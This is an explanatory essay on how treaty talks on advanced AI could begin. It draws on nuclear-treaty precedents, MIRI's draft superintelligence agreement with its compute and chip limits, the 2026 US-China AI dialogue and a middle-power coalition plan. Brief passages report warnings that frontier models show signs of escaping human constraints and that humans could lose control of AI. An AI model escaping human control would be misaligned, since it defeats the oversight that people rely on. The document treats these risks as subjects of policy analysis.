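# Starting Multilateral Treaty Negotiations on Advanced AI: Preconditions, Sequence and Obstacles

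## How negotiations on a multilateral treaty begin

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement among several states that binds those that join it under international law. Such treaties cover nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and the law of the sea. Some governments and researchers now want one on advanced AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time and their successors. They disagree about how to start. Some think the United States and China must reach an understanding before anybody else can do much. Others want a coalition of middle powers to begin. These are states that have diplomatic, economic or supply-chain weight but do not lead in building frontier AI. Still others want the United Nations to convene all states. There are also people who think states should not negotiate a binding treaty for now. Much of the disagreement is about the procedural question of who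 can open or stop talks.

The basic rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. It defines a treaty as any written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a document can be a treaty whatever its title. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, governments often choose the word "declaration" because they want to state aspirations without taking on duties, as in the 1992 Rio Declaration. But the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. A text is a legally binding instrument if the parties meant it to create legal rights and duties. If they only meant to announce a shared intention, it is a political declaration, and states can ignore it without breaking international law.

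### From first statements to a mandate

Negotiations begin with agenda-setting, in which a few governments, often pushed by campaigners and scientists, use joint statements, speeches and conferences to try to persuade the rest that a problem calls for a treaty. No formal rule applies at this stage and nobody has a veto, so these efforts usually fail because other governments are indifferent or because a powerful state presses its allies not to declare support.

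Next, governments hold informal talks to explore what a treaty could contain, without committing themselves to write one. Any government can host these talks. At the UN, a common format is the open-ended working group, where "open-ended" means that every member state may attend. Such a group can only study and recommend. Informal talks seldom collapse, but are more likely to continue without progress, since a state that dislikes the idea can attend for years and agree to nothing, or stay away and later call the result unrepresentative.

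Discussion becomes negotiation when states adopt a negotiating mandate, which authorises a body to negotiate a text and sets the subject, forum, deadline and legal aim. The UN General Assembly can give a mandate by resolution, the members of a standing body can adopt their own, and a group of like-minded governments can agree to begin. Opponents therefore concentrate their effort on the mandate. They can vote against it, object to it where the rules allow, or weaken it so that the body may "consider" or "discuss" a subject but has no instruction to produce a binding text.

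States usually choose the forum in the same decision. They can use an existing body with its own membership and practices, call a UN conference open to all states, or meet outside the UN with whichever states want to take part. The most important factor is whether the forum has a consensus rule, under which a decision passes only if no participating state objects. In a forum with this rule, such as the Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating body in Geneva, one government can stop a negotiation before it starts and do so again the following year.

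The negotiating states next agree on rules of procedure, which determine, among other things, how they will adopt the finished text. Article 9 of the Vienna Convention sets the default rules. Article 9(1) requires the consent of all the states that took part in drawing up the treaty, which suits an agreement between two or a few governments. Article 9(2) makes an exception for international conferences, where two thirds of the states "present and voting" can adopt the text unless the same majority decides to apply a different rule.

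The two-thirds majority is counted only among states that are present and voting. Absent states do not count towards the total, and under the General Assembly's rules neither do states that abstain. If 150 governments attend a conference and 30 of them abstain, 80 of the remaining 120 can adopt the treaty. By the same majority, a conference can decide to require consensus instead, which gives every participant a veto. States at a newly convened conference often choose consensus because they want to keep a reluctant power in the negotiations. Article 5 of the Convention leaves the rules of existing organisations in place, so a state that wants to escape a consensus rule in one of them generally has to take the subject elsewhere.

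### From a draft to binding law

During drafting, the president of the conference circulates a text, delegations propose amendments, and the president revises it until a version looks likely to pass. Time can run out, delegations may find that they never agreed on what the mandate meant, or an important state may walk out.

Adoption fixes the form and content of the text but binds no state, including those that voted for it. A state that opposes the text can demand a recorded vote or, in a consensus forum, block it.

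A minister's signature can bind a state if the treaty gives it that effect, but large multilateral treaties normally require ratification as well. Until it ratifies, a signatory is required only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It can end this duty by making clear that it does not intend to join.

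Ratification is the act by which a state, after its domestic approval process, accepts the treaty as binding. The interval between signature and ratification gives governments time to obtain this approval and change their own laws where necessary. Parliaments can withhold approval even if the government negotiated in earnest. In the United States, the Constitution requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present. A state that did not sign in time can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

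The last stage, entry into force, depends on a condition that the negotiators write into the treaty. This is usually a minimum number of ratifications, sometimes followed by a waiting period. Some treaties also require ratifications from a certain category of states. If the treaty sets no condition, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the consent of every state that negotiated it. A condition that names the most important states allows any one of them to block the treaty by not ratifying. Requiring only a few ratifications lets the treaty take effect sooner, but it may not bind the most important states, because under Article 34 a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it.

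### One treaty from start to finish

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons went through all these stages between 2012 and 2021, although most nuclear-armed states opposed it.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) grew out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most states agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and five recognised nuclear powers commit to negotiating on disarmament. In *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW*, the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt begins his account in 2010, when the parties to the NPT agreed by consensus to express "deep concern" at the humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. The non-nuclear states could then cite a phrase that the nuclear powers in the treaty had already accepted.

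Governments raised the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in a series of joint statements that gained support over time. According to *Humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons*, by the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, 16 governments delivered such a statement at an NPT preparatory meeting in 2012. In October that year, 35 governments delivered one in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee for disarmament, and called on all states to intensify their efforts to outlaw nuclear weapons. The list in the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on the humanitarian dimension of nuclear disarmament* (2012) includes the NATO members Denmark and Norway, and the Holy See as an observer. The number of governments supporting the statement reached 80 by April 2013 and 159 by 2015.

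Meanwhile, the informal talks had begun with a conference that Norway hosted in Oslo on 4 and 5 March 2013. Nearly 130 states attended, and the conference examined what a nuclear detonation would do to people, leaving deterrence theory aside. The chair's summary, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), ends by welcoming Mexico's offer to host a follow-up. The process continued largely in this way, with each host handing over to the next. Mexico held its conference in Nayarit in February 2014 and Austria held a third in Vienna that December, but none of the three had the authority to negotiate. Austria also issued a pledge to "fill the legal gap" on prohibition, which 108 governments had endorsed by June 2015.

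In December 2015 the General Assembly set up an open-ended working group, the second such group in three years, to consider what legal measures a world without nuclear weapons would need. The group held 30 substantive meetings between 22 February and 19 August 2016 (United Nations, 2016). *Group Seeks Nuclear Ban Negotiations* (Arms Control Association, 2016) notes that none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. Allies that rely on American nuclear weapons for protection did attend, and they preferred a series of practical steps, such as bringing the existing test-ban treaty into force. After several rewrites of the final report's most contentious paragraphs, many delegations expected it to pass by consensus. Australia then said it could not support the report and called for a vote, and the group adopted the report by 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions. Australia's objection would have blocked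 the report in a forum that required consensus, but here it led to a vote that put on record that a large majority wanted a conference in 2017.

States fought over the mandate that autumn. Mexico, Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Nigeria and South Africa proposed a draft resolution, which the First Committee approved on 27 October 2016 by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. Reif (2016), in *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks*, described the result as defying pressure from the major nuclear-armed powers. The full General Assembly then postponed its decision on the draft because of the budget implications, according to a United Nations press release.

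The UN General Assembly voted on 23 December 2016, with 113 states in favour, 35 against and 13 abstaining, while 32 did not vote (*Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations*, 2016). The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and Israel voted no. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea did not vote. Norway, which had hosted the first conference less than four years earlier, also voted no.

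*Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2017), UN General Assembly resolution 71/258, is a useful example because it has nearly all the parts of a mandate in a few short paragraphs. Its subject is the prohibition of nuclear weapons, "leading towards their total elimination", and its legal aim is a "legally binding instrument". The forum is a UN conference in New York, with all member states encouraged to take part. The conference follows the General Assembly's rules unless it agrees otherwise, which meant that no single state would have a veto. It has two sessions, from 27 to 31 March and from 15 June to 7 July 2017. The resolution sets no hard deadline, but participants were to make their "best endeavours" to finish as soon as possible and to report back to the Assembly, which would then decide how to proceed.

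The sponsors had also limited the conference's task to negotiating a prohibition. They acknowledged in the resolution's preamble that a world without nuclear weapons would need further measures for the verifiable destruction of the arsenals. Because the task was limited, the conference did not have to design an inspection system for warheads held by states that would not attend.

The delegations held a one-day organisational meeting on 16 February, according to the United Nations' *UN Conference on Treaty to Prohibit Nuclear Weapons* (2017), and then needed a little over four weeks of scheduled talks. The United Nations' *Conference to Negotiate Legally Binding Instrument Banning Nuclear Weapons Adopts Treaty* describes how Article 9's two-thirds rule was applied on the last day. The Dutch delegate objected to the text and asked for a recorded vote. She argued that its obligations conflicted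 with her country's NATO commitments, that nobody could verify compliance, and that the treaty undermined the NPT by setting up a parallel review process. The conference president, Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica, reminded delegates that adoption required two thirds of the states present and voting. The vote was 122 in favour and one against, with Singapore abstaining. Of the 123 votes cast for or against, 82 in favour would have been enough.

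The number of states voting no fell from 35 in December to one in July, mainly because most of the opponents did not take part. Several delegates who voted for the treaty said they regretted the absence of the nuclear-armed states. South Africa's delegate spoke of "incredible" pressure on her country to stay away. Kazakhstan would have preferred a text that everyone could accept, though it is hard to see how the conference could have produced one, given the Dutch delegate's objections to the treaty.

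The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature on 20 September 2017. It would enter into force 90 days after fifty states had ratified it, whichever states they were. Kimball (2020), in *Ban Treaty Set to Enter Into Force*, reported that Honduras became the fiftieth on 24 October 2020, which set the date at 22 January 2021. Jamaica, Nauru and Tuvalu had joined shortly before. By then 84 states had signed, according to JURIST's *UN treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons passes threshold to enter into force* (2020), but not the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel.

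No nuclear-armed state has joined since, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported. The parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a political declaration and nine decisions, and agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but postponed the trust fund that would pay for it. By then the treaty had 75 parties and a further 26 signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). More than 12,000 warheads remain, and under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the treaty does not bind the nine governments that own them.

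Procedurally, the case is encouraging for anyone who wants to start without the leading powers, because a determined majority obtained a mandate, a text and a treaty in force. The mandate took the longest to obtain, four years and two months from the First Committee statement of October 2012. Writing and adopting the treaty took another six and a half months, and it entered into force three and a half years after that.

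### Where advanced AI stands in December 2026

Advanced AI is early in this sequence, somewhere between agenda-setting and informal talks. States have concluded one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and is not designed to control the most capable systems. Governments also agreed in November 2026 to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether those rules will be binding. Neither is a negotiation on advanced AI in general.

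The closest thing the UN has to a forum for negotiating an AI treaty is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 together with an independent scientific panel. Every member state can take part, as can companies, researchers and civil society groups. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe it as a "non-negotiating format", meant for exchanging practices and discussing the panel's reports rather than drafting treaties. It meets for two days a year and gets no new money from the UN's regular budget. The first session was due in Geneva in July 2026 and the second in May 2027. Camelli and de Mooij would like the Dialogue to work towards a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a framework with annexes that governments could negotiate, including one on testing frontier models. The Dialogue's present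 terms don't allow this, so states would presumably have to give it a new task first. Even then, much of what they propose would be guidelines and declarations.

No body appears to hold a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on advanced AI, though the evidence is partly indirect. Camelli and de Mooij were writing in January 2026, so they could not cover later decisions by the General Assembly, which often takes its decisions late in the year, as it did with resolution 71/258. But in September 2026 the leaders who signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) were still asking UN members to "explore creating an international institution", and they would be unlikely to ask for this if a negotiation were already under way. Their request is closer to the 2012 joint statements on nuclear weapons than to the 2016 resolution, because they asked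 neither for a treaty nor for a date on which to start negotiating one.

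## The view that the United States and China must agree first

Some people think the United States and China must agree first because most frontier AI developers are in these two countries, and a treaty that neither has joined would not restrict those developers' work. They expect a treaty written by other states alone to have the same result as the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect without binding any nuclear-armed state.

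Each government also has a reason not to stop alone, because it would cede to its rival whatever economic and military advantage the technology brings. Even if both promised to stop, each would worry that the other was continuing in secret. On this view, only a bargain between the two can remove the reason to race, and other states cannot make that bargain for them, however many vote for it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has set out this argument in detail. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the two countries stopped together but did not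 enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These figures are rough, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how far today's systems are from superintelligence.

An agreement between the United States and China would eventually have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues expect this expansion to follow fairly easily. The two governments could offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could impose sanctions on those that refused to join.

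### The agreement that MIRI's governance team drafted

Scher and colleagues published a full draft treaty in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* followed in May 2026. Under the first of the draft's fifteen articles, each party promises not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for that ability before someone had built such a system, so the draft limits the inputs needed to build it. If a developer exceeds those limits without permission, the parties assume that it is trying to build superintelligence, whatever its stated aims.

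An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and its decisions must be unanimous, so each can veto budgets, policies, short-notice inspections and amendments. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body monitors training and chips and updates the definitions. Its director-general can change important thresholds in an emergency, but the changes expire after thirty days unless the Council approves them. Scher and colleagues kept the Council small because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer governments have to consent.

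The draft limits the computation in a training run, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and the size of chip clusters. It measures clusters against the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| What the draft limits | Threshold | Rule above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | 10²² FLOP | The developer needs approval and accepts monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
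| Any training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| A cluster of AI chips | 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must move the chips to a monitored facility |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so both exceed the limit. MIRI notes that by 2025 developers had trained around 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but the leading companies would have to stop training new frontier models. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give on-site approval for any training run in the monitored range.

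The cluster threshold slows cheating. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But they could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so an owner could still do a run in the monitored range without inspectors seeing it. To stop owners from splitting a large cluster on paper, the draft counts chips together if they are in one place, have a fast connection, or work jointly over a network.

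Limits on computation also weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 27 times as much computation today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial and "normally a bad idea".

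All of this would be a lot to ask of two rivals as an opening offer, and Scher and colleagues present it as an end goal. MIRI describes one way to get there in stages:

1. The two governments jointly promise not to use AI for such things as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each starts to track chips and research at home, and they share a limited amount of information.
2. They open secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials, disclose some of what their most capable systems can do, and notify each other before major training runs.
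3. They negotiate verifiable limits on training and test the methods of checking together. The result becomes a binding agreement, which other countries then join.

Treaty negotiations start only in the last stage. Either government could take the earlier steps without a mandate from a legislature or a UN body, which makes this route quicker to begin than the one that led to the nuclear ban treaty.

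Other states would join a system that the United States and China had already designed. Members could own large clusters under supervision, while the parties would deny chips and chip-making equipment to states outside. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, the parties could respond with sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities. New members would have staff in the technical body's research division. The Council could also admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI, though presumably only if both founding countries agreed.

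### What the two governments did in 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. The two have since begun much more modest talks. They first discussed AI during their trade negotiations, just before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, according to the Chinese state radio text *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (杨, 2026). In those meetings, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concentrated on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

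The summit produced two commitments on AI, which each government announced in its own words. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American version from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), in which the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on the technology's benefits and dangers. The next exchange was to take place by November, and there would be a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents.

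Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports in English that the United States and China "agreed to establish a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)", with the next round in November. They also agreed to establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The Chinese version of the agreement is the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), the official list of outcomes.

The two versions match closely in substance. The most visible difference is the name. According to the White House, both sides agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but Xinhua's list uses the ordinary Chinese term and does not mention such an agreement. The US administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the American name does not mean that the two governments have set up talks about systems far beyond human ability.

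Neither version creates a legal obligation. Both describe an exchange of views rather than a negotiation, and neither mentions limits on training. Stan and Berkowitz both point out that the governments have not explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts in the article valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

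In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a longer version of the story, adds that this meant testing before release. It also reports that when President Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

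Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent said on television the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He did not mention a written text. The reported agreement resembles the joint promise in MIRI's first stage, although it concerns military decisions rather than attacks on infrastructure.

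It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. The Reuters report covers what the leaders discussed but does not mention a separate session. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, still described the next round as due that month. Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step. But an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, so he wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

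The two governments have taken a few of the easier steps in MIRI's stages, and not in order. The incident channel belongs to the second stage, but they have not announced the disclosures and advance notice of training runs that should accompany it.

The United States and China are still competing over the chips on which any such agreement would depend. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the two leaders held hands and hugged briefly, but that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. The analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026)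 thought the new chip restrictions could strain the détente. The restrictions might also make a bargain more attractive to China if the United States offered to ease them, but nothing in the announcements of either summit suggests that it did.

### What Chinese officials and state media want from the talks

Chinese officials welcome talks with the United States but do not accept that the two countries should settle AI governance between them. In an exchange reported in Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun at a briefing on 28 September whether the new dialogue meant that China was changing its position. The reporter pointed out that China had long favoured a broad multilateral approach and had recently helped to found an international organisation for AI cooperation, while the new arrangement looked closer to the narrow American approach.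 Guo replied that China had always wanted the UN to be the main channel. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that he also said China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the intergovernmental dialogue.

Other Chinese statements come closer to the view that the United States and China should lead. Diao Daming, a Renmin University scholar quoted by 杨, said that dialogue between them would give global AI governance "dual-engine" leadership. He also said that both had the ability and responsibility to manage the pace and direction of AI development. According to a Caixin headline, Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control.

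*玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, gives the most specific account of what China wanted from the November round. Citing a person involved in the talks on the Chinese side, it reports that the two governments meant to take up concrete problems in November. It proposes that they first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. It says they should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. It also calls for more countries to have a voice. A duty to report, with consequences for breaking it, would go further than anything in the September announcements.

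In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in a Chinese outlet this authoritative. The essay matters here because the case for a bargain depends on both governments coming to fear the technology itself, not only each other. But a theoretical essay does not commit the government to anything, and none of the Chinese statements cited here proposes a limit on training.

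### How the superpowers began the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble and first article on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty is also the obvious precedent for the sequence they propose, because two hostile superpowers wrote most of the text and other countries then joined.

But other states had raised the subject. In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution that called for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1965 the United States and the Soviet Union put forward rival drafts. That November the Assembly asked the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva co-chaired by the two superpowers, to negotiate a treaty urgently. Its resolution required an "acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between states with nuclear weapons and states without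 them.

The committee then made little progress for more than a year because the Soviet Union objected to an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, saying it would bring West Germany closer to nuclear weapons. The Americans let the plan lapse, and in late 1966 the two sides privately agreed on the wording of the ban on transferring weapons. On 24 August 1967 they submitted separate but identical drafts to the committee. They still disagreed about inspections, so they left that article blank.

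Over the next ten months, the other states obtained several changes. The August drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and other states pressed for more, and Article VI of the final treaty obliges every party to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. The superpowers had proposed a treaty of unlimited duration, but Italy and others objected, and the final text provides for a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty. States without nuclear weapons also secured stronger promises of help with civilian nuclear technology. They did not get a timetable for disarmament or a binding guarantee against nuclear attack.

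The General Assembly endorsed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The treaty entered into force in March 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and forty other states had ratified it. France had left its seat empty on the committee that negotiated the treaty, and the People's Republic of China did not yet represent China at the UN. Both already had nuclear weapons, and neither joined until 1992. The treaty now has 191 parties, as Scher and colleagues note, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea built them after leaving.

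This history supports the view on one important point. By the end of 1965 the committee had a mandate, a forum and two drafts, but it could not produce a treaty until the superpowers settled their dispute. The remaining work then took less than a year.

The General Assembly gave the mandate for negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty almost two years before the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, so the case does not show that other states must wait for the superpowers before they begin. The mandate also called for a balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and the smaller states could later hold the superpowers to it.

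The bargain was also easier than the one MIRI proposes. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their own weapons and asked other states to forgo weapons that most of them did not have. The MIRI draft would require the United States and China to halt the AI work in which they lead. The later treaties in which the superpowers limited their own arsenals might be a closer parallel. One of these, START I, took nine years of intermittent talks.

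The Non-Proliferation Treaty was worth having during the 22 years that France and China stayed out, because two additional modest arsenals did not defeat its purpose. If MIRI is right about the danger, a treaty on superintelligence could not work with absences that long. Scher and colleagues regard a single superintelligence built outside their agreement as comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange. The United States and China would therefore have to bring in every capable state within a few years, and nuclear diplomacy never achieved anything like that.

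### The objection that everyone else has to wait

This route depends on two governments that have shown little interest in it. Trump is reluctant to add guardrails, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, responded to the new dialogue by warning against any "drift toward global governance". China's government is more willing to talk about rules but has not offered to slow its own developers. If no treaty can start until both governments are ready, either can prevent one by doing nothing. The leaders who signed the Finnish president's appeal in September evidently did not want to leave the matter to the United States and China.

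The complaint is also about fairness. People everywhere would bear the consequences of a catastrophe, but under the MIRI draft two governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, and could authorise force against states that had no part in the decision. It is also doubtful that the two could run such a system alone. MIRI notes that most AI chips pass through TSMC, a Taiwan-based company that relies on machines made only by the Dutch company ASML. The United States and China would need the Dutch government's cooperation from the start, and would have to deal with Taiwan, over which they are in dispute.

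Supporters can reply that choosing another forum would not make the two governments less reluctant. If they refuse to limit their developers in a bilateral agreement, they will presumably refuse in a UN treaty too. MIRI argues that political will is often missing until "suddenly it isn't", and that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could create it quickly. Having a draft and tested methods of checking compliance ready would then save time that might be scarce. On fairness, supporters can point to 1968, when states without nuclear weapons changed a text that the superpowers had written.

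The reply is convincing about how the process must end, since no treaty can halt frontier development unless the United States and China accept it, and the nuclear ban treaty gives little reason to think that other states can shame them into accepting. Its account of how negotiations could begin is weaker. MIRI can describe events that might change the two governments' minds, but neither government controls when those events will happen. The 1968 precedent also depended partly on a mandate that other states had voted for while the superpowers still disagreed. Smaller states had bargaining power then because the treaty was pointless without their signatures. Most states today have less to withhold because they have no frontier developers to restrain, although a few supply chips, equipment or data centres.

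## The view that a coalition of middle powers should start

Other states do not have to wait for the United States and China if they can write a treaty among themselves and leave it open for others to join. Middle powers are the obvious candidates to start, because their citizens would suffer from a catastrophe caused by an American or Chinese AI system, but their governments have little say over how companies build one. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not require them to invite the two leading powers to a conference, or to stop negotiating if those powers stay away.

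Researchers at Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, have developed this argument furthest. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, they argue that if states did not coordinate and AI took over most AI research, the leader's advantage would keep growing, because the best AI would also produce the fastest improvements. They expect that either one superpower would gain a decisive advantage over everybody else, humans would lose control of the technology, or a country that was falling behind would attack the leader's programme and start a major war.

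A middle power does badly in each case. It has little chance of winning the race, and on its own it cannot make a superpower stop. It could ally with one side and hope that side wins, a strategy the researchers call "Vassal's Wager". This works only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI and avoids a devastating war. Even then, the ally could do nothing if the patron later violated its sovereignty. The researchers conclude that most middle powers would be better off preventing anyone from building superintelligence. They also see a reason to hurry, since other countries will lose diplomatic leverage as American and Chinese companies automate more of the economy.

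Much of this depends on the assumption that access to AI will outweigh everything else in world politics. The researchers accept that the future is harder to predict if progress stalls before AI can automate research. In that case, siding with a superpower would look more like the alliances that many of these countries already have. A milder argument does not need the assumption. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) argues that middle powers can gain influence through partnerships built on complementary strengths, and that this is more realistic than trying to become independent in AI.

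### The agreement proposed by researchers at Conjecture and ControlAI

In 2025 the same researchers designed a binding agreement that middle powers could start without either superpower. Members would adopt a system for checking compliance, such as Articles IV to IX of the draft by Scher and colleagues, which restrict training, chips and research. The researchers wrote no new technical limits and concentrated on how a group of states could push reluctant powers into such a system.

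Any state could sign, but the agreement would take effect only once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population. Until then, governments could show each other that they were willing to take part without giving up much or provoking anyone. The researchers consider this threshold high enough to put real pressure on the superpowers and low enough to reach without them.

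Members would then have four main tasks:

- They would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The researchers cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for restrictions of this kind.
- They would agree on red lines for AI research outside the system and attach a penalty to each. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
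- They would impose each penalty together, so that outsiders knew in advance what would trigger it and any retaliation fell on the whole group.
- They would recognise the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would let members claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases.

The pressure to join is supposed to grow with membership, because each new member shrinks the group of countries with which an outsider can trade freely. The researchers argue that at some point either superpower could severely weaken the other by joining, and the last holdout would be isolated from the rest of the world.

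The self-defence clause is legally doubtful. The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the Charter prevails over other treaties. Members could promise not to criticise each other for attacking a data centre, but they could not make the attack lawful by agreeing that research counts as an armed attack.

The import restrictions would also hurt the members. The strongest public models are American and the best models with downloadable weights are Chinese, so companies in member states would lose access to tools they already use. A government would have to be very worried about superintelligence to accept this, and so far none has proposed it.

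### The call led by Norway and Finland

Governments have acted much more cautiously. In mid-September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was in close contact with colleagues abroad about AI, the week after an Anthropic researcher had publicly warned about the speed of development. He argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

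On 21 September Norway and Finland led a group of governments in issuing *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

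"Explore" is a weak verb. A government could satisfy it by holding discussions, and could sign the call but later oppose every actual design for an institution. The weak wording probably made it easier to recruit signatories as different as Germany, Kazakhstan and Kenya. The request for mandatory testing is also incomplete, because it is addressed to companies and does not specify which authority would make the tests mandatory.

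The idea of convening states when models reach capability thresholds is more specific. States would have to agree on the thresholds, and someone would have to measure the models. The signatories attempted neither. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit developers from exceeding its limits, whereas the institution proposed in the call would convene governments after a developer had crossed a threshold.

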